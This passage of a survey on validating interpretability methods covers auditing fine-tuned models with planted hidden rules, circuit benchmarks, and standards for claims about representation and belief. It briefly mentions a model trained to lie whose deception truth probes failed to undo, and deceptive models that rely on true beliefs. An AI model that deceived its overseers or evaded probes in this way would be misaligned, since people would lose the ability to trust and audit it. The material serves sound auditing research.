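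An auditor might not need any tool if the model can explain its rule. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to give only answers, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason that names fields the rule doesn't use. To get an explanation, they started the reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue.

They tried 18 methods and variants, including these:

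- **Gradients** measure how much small changes to each field's representation at the input would affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching (RelP) is a refined version that changes how the calculation passes back through the network.
- **The logit lens** supplies the words it decodes at each layer.
- **Sparse autoencoders** supply the latents that seem most relevant to the answer, with written descriptions.
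- **Circuit tracing** draws a graph of how learned features influence one another and the answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Only the second row uses the model's explanation:

| Added to the transcript | Answers only | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
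| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models for their reasons worked better than any tool when the reasons they gave were true. When they gave false reasons or none, RelP improved predictions by about 4 to 5 percentage points over the transcript, and ordinary gradients by about 3. The other tools made little difference, and circuit tracing sometimes made the predictions worse. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the differences between methods are more certain than those margins suggest because the methods were tested on the same models.

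RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. On models trained to give only answers, it raised the F1 score for the fields named in GPT-5.1's rule from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. Predicting the answers also requires the right thresholds and combination of fields, which are hard to work out from 10 examples. With four-field rules, even the predictions made using RelP were right only 61 per cent of the time.

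### Gains without a look inside

Zhong and colleagues also tried a method that used neither a language model nor an interpretability tool. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the 10 known answers, and combined the votes of the rest. It scored 77.1 per cent on the models that gave only answers and 78.5 per cent on those that gave false reasons. Both scores were about the same as those of ordinary gradients, and the second was almost as high as RelP's. The method's only advantage over GPT-5.1 was its assumption that the rule was a tree.

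This matters for how to interpret the gains. Zhong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $Y$ is the model's answer to a new input $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the transcript and $V$ is the model's explanation. The mutual information $I$ is what the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond everything else available. If it reveals nothing more, the gain must be zero.

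But the proof is about the best possible predictor, and the tree vote shows that GPT-5.1 isn't one, because it didn't use all the information in the transcript. A tool could also raise GPT-5.1's score just by drawing attention to a pattern already in the transcript, so the gain in the table doesn't by itself show that a tool found something inside the network.

### Deciding fields and present fields

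Better evidence comes from the tools' scores for each field. Zhong and colleagues took the five two-valued fields in the car models and calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, and how much more depended on whether the rule used that field:

| Tool | Which field (%) | Whether the rule uses it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradients | 5.3 | 19.0 |
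| Logit lens | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| Autoencoder, distinctive latents | 32.9 | 0.2 |
| Autoencoder, latents chosen by gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The logit lens scored some field names higher than others regardless of the rule. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because it would give nearly the same scores to "the prompt mentions the brand" and "the answer depends on the brand". Across all ten fields, the average AUROC for telling the rule's fields from the others was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients, and about 0.50 for the logit lens and the autoencoders.

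The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Its score for a field counts the latents whose written descriptions mention that field, so it can miss a latent that responds to the rule but has a poor description. The autoencoders were also made for Gemma before fine-tuning, so they may have no latent for a rule the model learned later. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, partly to reduce this mismatch, but the autoencoders still did no better than the transcript.

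The way Zhong and colleagues calculated F1 helps explain the success of gradients. They counted a field as relevant if changing its value changed the model's answer often enough, and a gradient estimates something very similar. An auditor could get the same information by changing "used" to "new" in the prompt and checking the answer, but *Pando* doesn't allow this because the 10 inputs are fixed. Since the gradients are measured at the input, they are evidence that the model uses a field, but not of where it stores the rule.

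### Networks with a known algorithm

To test claims about layers, researchers need to know what happens inside the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this possible with a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights without training. One of its programs calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first layer's feed-forward block marks each "x" with a 1, and the second layer's attention averages the marks. For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

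The right answer is known for every layer here, but a probe could still easily mislead because each token's embedding already identifies the token. A probe for "this token is an x" would succeed before the first layer had marked anything.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compressed the variables into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compressed network had apparently switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

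Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small networks to follow known algorithms, nearly all taken from compiled programs. During training, they repeatedly replaced one component's activations with its activations on another input. The network's answer had to change exactly as the algorithm's would if the component had a role in the algorithm, and stay correct if it had none. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights do.

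Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare methods for finding circuits, the sets of connections that produce an answer. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits worked out by hand, found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

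Replacing components outside the known circuits with their average activations did not change the answers, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues point out that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, though they accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

Researchers still use both resources. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles programs with *Tracr* and converts the results into transformers with more realistic weights. But the networks are tiny and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on their networks because these had too few features for the results to mean much.

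### Would the results carry over?

All these tests face the objection that a network may store planted content differently from what it learns in ordinary training, so a tool could succeed by detecting traces of the planting. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives good evidence that this can happen. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning revealed what the fine-tuning was about, even on unrelated text. According to the paper, these signals are artificially strong compared with those from realistic training.

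*Pando* seems to avoid this problem. When Wang and colleagues decoded the same kind of activation difference in the 80 car models, only about 1.4 per cent of the resulting words were related to the task.

A related objection is that a method can do well on a benchmark without improving anyone's understanding of the network. The tree vote is one example. In another, Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predictions. Its best version scored 82.7 per cent on the car models, compared with 80.7 for RelP. Its changes included listing one-field rules that fitted the 10 answers and telling GPT-5.1 to start with simple rules. These are sensible ways to guess a small decision tree, but they reveal nothing new about the network.

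The usual reply is that planted tests are most useful when a tool fails them. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find the circuit in a tiny network, it won't give faithful results in a large one. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about *Pando*.

This seems right as long as the planted case is easier for the tool in every way that matters, but sometimes it isn't. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained until they matched the algorithm perfectly. The small gradients may explain why edge attribution patching did badly, and if so, its failure is weak evidence about ordinary networks. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties that real models have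 and compiled ones lack.

Wang and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in *Pando*. The fine-tuned models had lost some general ability, scoring about 86 per cent of the original model's result on a conversation test. They lost less when the same 80 rules were planted again using preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to improve most in the models that recovered the most general ability. Changes in four measures of model quality explained 25 per cent of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed.

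In one model, whose rule depended mainly on the brand, retraining moved "BMW" towards the top of the lens's word lists in the cases where "BMW" usually decided the answer. Prediction accuracy rose from 56 to 76 per cent. Some of the lens's failure in *Pando* may come from how the rules were planted. However, the evidence is a correlation and a single example, and Wang and colleagues don't show that the lens would beat the transcript on average after retraining. They found no reliable relationship for most of the other tools.

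Wang and colleagues also found that, among the original models, the tools worked better on the more capable ones, but this correlation disappeared once they adjusted for the simplicity of the rule. Predictions from the transcript alone, which can't depend on how readable the network is, were also better for the more capable models. Both patterns arose because simpler rules are easier to guess and do less damage when planted.

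*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several training methods to teach a model the same habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military, and found that the results of interpretability tools depended strongly on the method. Wang and colleagues repeated part of this work on 19 models. After adjusting for differences between the habits, they found a 96 per cent chance that the logit lens would show the habit more clearly in a model trained on preferences than in one trained on examples or documents.

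The reply works for some failures but not others. If a tool fails on a planted rule, the planting method may have removed something the tool needs, and planting the same rule another way would help to check this. The argument for gradients depends less on how a model acquired its rule, because gradients measure whether the answer responds to a field. But with real models, there are rarely only ten labelled fields to choose from, and *InterpBench* shows that gradients can be unreliable too.

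## Proposed standards of evidence

Researchers studying ordinary models rarely have a planted answer to check a metric against, so several have proposed standards for what other evidence a claim needs. The proposals draw on philosophy, econometrics and psychology, and they differ on what it takes for a network to hold a piece of information.

### Representing a property

Machine-learning researchers often call any list of activations a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a layer's activations represent a property in this stricter sense:

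1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The first criterion is easy to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age even though no cognitive system is involved. The paper also requires that later processing be sensitive to what a state is about.

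Harding tests for information with a probe that succeeds on unseen examples. Testing for use takes an intervention that reduces the information, leaves everything else unchanged and makes the output worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so the intervention has to make every plausible probe less certain, not just the one the researcher happened to train. If $g$ is a probe, $h$ the original activations and $a(h)$ the altered ones, the condition is

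$$H\big(g(a(h))\big)>H\big(g(h)\big)\quad\text{for every plausible successful probe } g,$$

where the entropy $H$ is high when the probe is undecided. Training a new probe after an ablation is a partial check on this condition. Harding suggests counting only linear probes, and only the smallest ones that succeed, but leaves open exactly which probes are plausible.

It is also difficult to change one property and leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations carry information about many properties. In "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". An intervention that removes the information that "man" is singular might also remove something else the model needs, and the answer would then get worse because of that loss rather than the missing information about number.

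The third criterion is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines BERT classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if the activations can represent a noun as a verb. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a network gives the wrong output because part of it represents two different inputs as the same.

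*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task, so the same activations could represent a property in one task but not in another. This task dependence fits stored facts poorly, since the weights stay the same when the task changes.

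### Representing a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They consider it redundant to also require that a representation be capable of misrepresentation, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark them wrongly.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, but it isn't enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested published truth probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent after they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A good probe can also score poorly on accuracy. If researchers have trained a model to believe that cakes bake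 at 450°F, a probe that reads this belief correctly will be marked wrong because the belief is false.

Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and to give the same result when a statement is reworded, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should be classified the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, can be coherent too.

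Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because it makes the representation useful to researchers. They expect that researchers may find uniformity with better tools where they don't with current ones. A lack of uniformity is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't track truth.

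The use criterion requires the output to depend on the representation in the way it would depend on a belief. If a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, shifting its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should make the advice worse. However, the expected effect depends on the model's objective, because a deceptive model also needs true beliefs to deceive well.

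Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad turn similar requirements into tests for truth probes. Their five criteria are selectivity and the four in this table:

| Criterion | What the probe or its direction must do |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Classify new statements on the same subject correctly |
| Generalization | Classify statements on other subjects correctly |
| Manipulation | Change the model's output when researchers shift activations along it |
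| Locality | Affect mainly the words relevant to truth |

One proposed test measures manipulation and locality together. Researchers shift the activations after "The city of Riga is in" towards "true" and then away from it, and record how the log-probabilities of "Latvia" and of a random control change. In an invented example, the first shift raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and the control by 0.2, and the second lowers them by 0.4 and 0.2. The effect specific to the right answer is then (0.5 + 0.4) − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

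Across 16 models and three data sets, the standardised effect on the output was 0.439 for the paper's own probe, 0.411 for an earlier probe, TTPD, and 0.155 for a simple difference between the averages for true and false statements. TTPD's effect was nearly the largest, but it did much worse than the paper's own probe on correlation and generalisation. A direction can therefore affect whether the output is true without being a good detector of truth. The effect size is an absolute value, so by itself it doesn't establish that shifting towards "true" made the right answer more likely.

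### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour the method explains, how stable its results are, whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They define three scores for the causal dimension.

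Let $M$ be the model's average performance on some behaviour. Let $M_{-S}$ be its performance when researchers replace the activations of a set of components $S$ with reference values, and $M_{S}$ its performance when they replace everything except $S$. Then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{-S}}{M},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{S}}{M}.$$

Specificity is the absolute effect of ablating $S$ on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours.

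Suppose a model names the right city for 80 per cent of landmarks. Ablating $S$ reduces this to 20 per cent, so the necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. With only $S$ intact, the model gets 48 per cent right, so the sufficiency is 48/80 = 0.6. If ablating $S$ also lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on painters' birthplaces and 10 on grammar, the specificity is 60/(60 + 20 + 10) = 0.67.

These formulas don't subtract chance accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, a model with no working components would still be right about half the time, so an empty set would have a sufficiency of 50/80 = 0.625. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with that of a random set of the same size, which would reveal this problem.

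The scores also don't measure storage. In the imagined six-layer network, the activations of layer 3 at "Needle" have a necessity of 1, although that layer only passes the fact on. The feed-forward block of layer 2 stores the fact, but its sufficiency is 0 because it can't produce "Seattle" without the later layers. Specificity can mislead too, because a block that stores three kinds of fact and affects each equally has a specificity of only 0.33 for each.

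Redundant storage makes necessity especially misleading. Suppose blocks A and B each contain a complete copy of the landmark facts, and either copy is enough for the model's usual 80 per cent:

| Ablated | Accuracy (%) | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who ablates one block at a time would conclude that neither block matters. Sufficiency has the opposite problem, because A together with the parts that read it scores 1, which might suggest that the model stores the facts only in A. With three copies, even ablating every pair would reveal nothing, and a network has far too many components to test every combination. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that redundant pathways often make strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve.

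Redundancy can also make a result depend on the order of the search. Suppose a method removes components one at a time and keeps any whose removal lowers performance. If components A and B are redundant and the method tries A first, it removes A and keeps B. If it tries B first, it removes B and keeps A. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) covers this in its checklist for circuits. Besides necessity, sufficiency and null baselines, the checklist requires results to be stable when researchers change the random seed or the way the method breaks ties. A toy example in the paper passed most of the checks but failed the seed and tie-breaking checks.

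### Validation and identification

Even a high necessity score supports a claim about storage only under certain assumptions. Econometricians expect authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which data justify a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should do the same. They distinguish validation from identification because a metric can show that an intervention changed the output without showing why.

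The examples cover four methods, including activation patching and causal abstraction. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, as causal tracing does. Causal abstraction matches parts of a network to variables in a simpler causal model.

| Method | Usual metric | Assumptions the metric doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the answer | The effect doesn't pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
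| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Change in behaviour | The latents are the network's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | Agreement with the simpler model | The search found a real match, not a spurious one |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The information is in one place and the ablation removed all of it |

The evidence cited for the second row is a study by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If the latents depend on the autoencoder's size, steering successfully with one of them doesn't show that it is a basic unit of the network.

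Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation metric to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. The two that kept them separate were both mainly about how such metrics fail.

Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They judged that 19 or 26 papers had substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

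Lin and Liu treat the absence of dedicated sections as their most robust finding. However, the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and abstracts don't normally show whether the main text has such a section. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point because it included the main text. But it had only one coder, and ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is.

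Under the proposed standards, authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the evidence that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

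Sections that state assumptions could help readers see what to test. For example, treating a successful edit as evidence of storage assumes that edits work best where a model stores a fact. Experiments by Hase and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, however, and Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

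*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the kind of claim a paper makes with the kind of evidence it presents. A paper overclaims if, for example, it infers causation from a probe alone, or describes "the" circuit for a task without testing alternatives. Four of the language models used to rate the claims judged between 34.4 and 50.5 per cent of them to be overclaims, depending on the model.

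The claim that a fact is localised may mean that the fact can be read from a few units, that intervening on a few units changes the model's answer, or that changing a few weights changes the fact. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A claim about reading also needs a comparison with the rest of the network, since the same fact may be just as readable elsewhere. All three claims depend on how many units or weights count as "a few".

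*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes a similar distinction for learned features. A feature may predict sentiment, help steer it, or be part of how the model itself computes it, and each claim needs its own test.

Drawing on psychology, Freiesleben also recommends working out how a construct should relate to other constructs before designing a test for it, though the advice is about benchmarks rather than layers. Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes something similar for claims about a network's internals. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene at several strengths with proper controls, and then check whether the claim holds on a different kind of data. Registering the prediction makes it harder to explain away a failure by blaming the experiment.

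### Two facts and two methods

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design can test whether two metrics measure the same thing. In a hypothetical example, researchers make 100 copies of a network and plant two facts in the same layer of each: that a fictitious tower is in Lisbon and that a fictitious painter was born in Peru. They randomly choose how long to train each copy on each fact, so copies that hold one fact firmly are no more likely than others to hold the other firmly.

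They measure each fact in two ways. The probe score is the probability that a probe trained on real towers or painters gives to the planted answer. The ablation score is how far the model's own probability for that answer falls when they ablate the layer. The table gives correlations across the 100 copies, with the reliability of each measure in brackets:

| | A, probe | B, probe | A, ablation | B, ablation |
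|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| B, probe | 0.15 | (0.88) | | |
| A, ablation | 0.68 | 0.08 | (0.84) | |
| B, ablation | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.12 | (0.82) |

The two methods' scores correlate for fact A (0.68) and for fact B (0.64), which is evidence of convergent validity. Correlations between different facts are much lower, both across methods (0.06 and 0.08) and within a single method (0.15 and 0.12), which is evidence of discriminant validity. This pattern supports the claim that both methods measure how firmly the layer holds a particular fact.

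The results could instead have looked like this:

| | A, probe | B, probe | A, ablation | B, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| B, probe | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| A, ablation | 0.30 | 0.29 | (0.84) | |
| B, ablation | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.70 | (0.82) |

Every measure is as reliable as before, and the methods still correlate at 0.30 on fact A, which is clearly above zero with 100 copies. But the probe score for A correlates almost as well with the ablation score for B (0.26), and the two probe scores correlate at 0.75 although the researchers planted the facts independently. Both methods mostly measure something other than the individual facts, perhaps the overall size of the layer's activations. A researcher who checked only whether the methods agreed on A might miss this and report a success.

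This conclusion depends on the planting. In ordinary networks, scores for two facts might correlate because better-trained networks know more of both.

It would be harder to interpret a third result, in which the probe scores closely follow how long each copy trained on a fact but hardly correlate with the ablation scores. The probe might be detecting something the model never uses. Or both methods might work, but many copies of the network might have a spare version of the fact in another layer, so that ablating this one does little. The design assumes that both methods are meant to measure the same construct, but a probe measures what is decodable and an ablation measures what the model uses.

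### Does stored knowledge have to be used?

The standards conflict most over whether a model must use the information it encodes. Harding, like Herrmann and Levinstein, includes use among the criteria for representation because representations are meant to explain what a model does, and information that never affects the output can't explain that.

For other purposes, the requirement is too strict. A company that must remove someone's phone number from a model needs to know whether the number is in the weights, even if no ordinary prompt brings it out. Likewise, in the injection benchmark of Chang and colleagues, every weight vector trained on a sentence counts as correct, whether or not the model needs it. A researcher who wants to detect deception may need only a signal that a probe can read reliably.

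One compromise is to say that a model stores a fact if its output would depend on that fact for at least one input. The model would then still store the Space Needle's location while processing a prompt about Paris, and a spare copy that becomes active only after damage would also count as stored. This definition seems closer to the ordinary meaning of knowledge than requiring the model to use the fact on every prompt tested. It also fits Harding's criteria if the task includes a question about the Space Needle.

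The compromise makes it hard to show that a model doesn't store a fact, because however many prompts fail, another might elicit it. Failed interventions don't prove that the information is absent either. Adding the truth probe's direction almost never made Jayabahu's lying model truthful, yet the model must have used the secret bit, since it gave rivals the opposite value every time.
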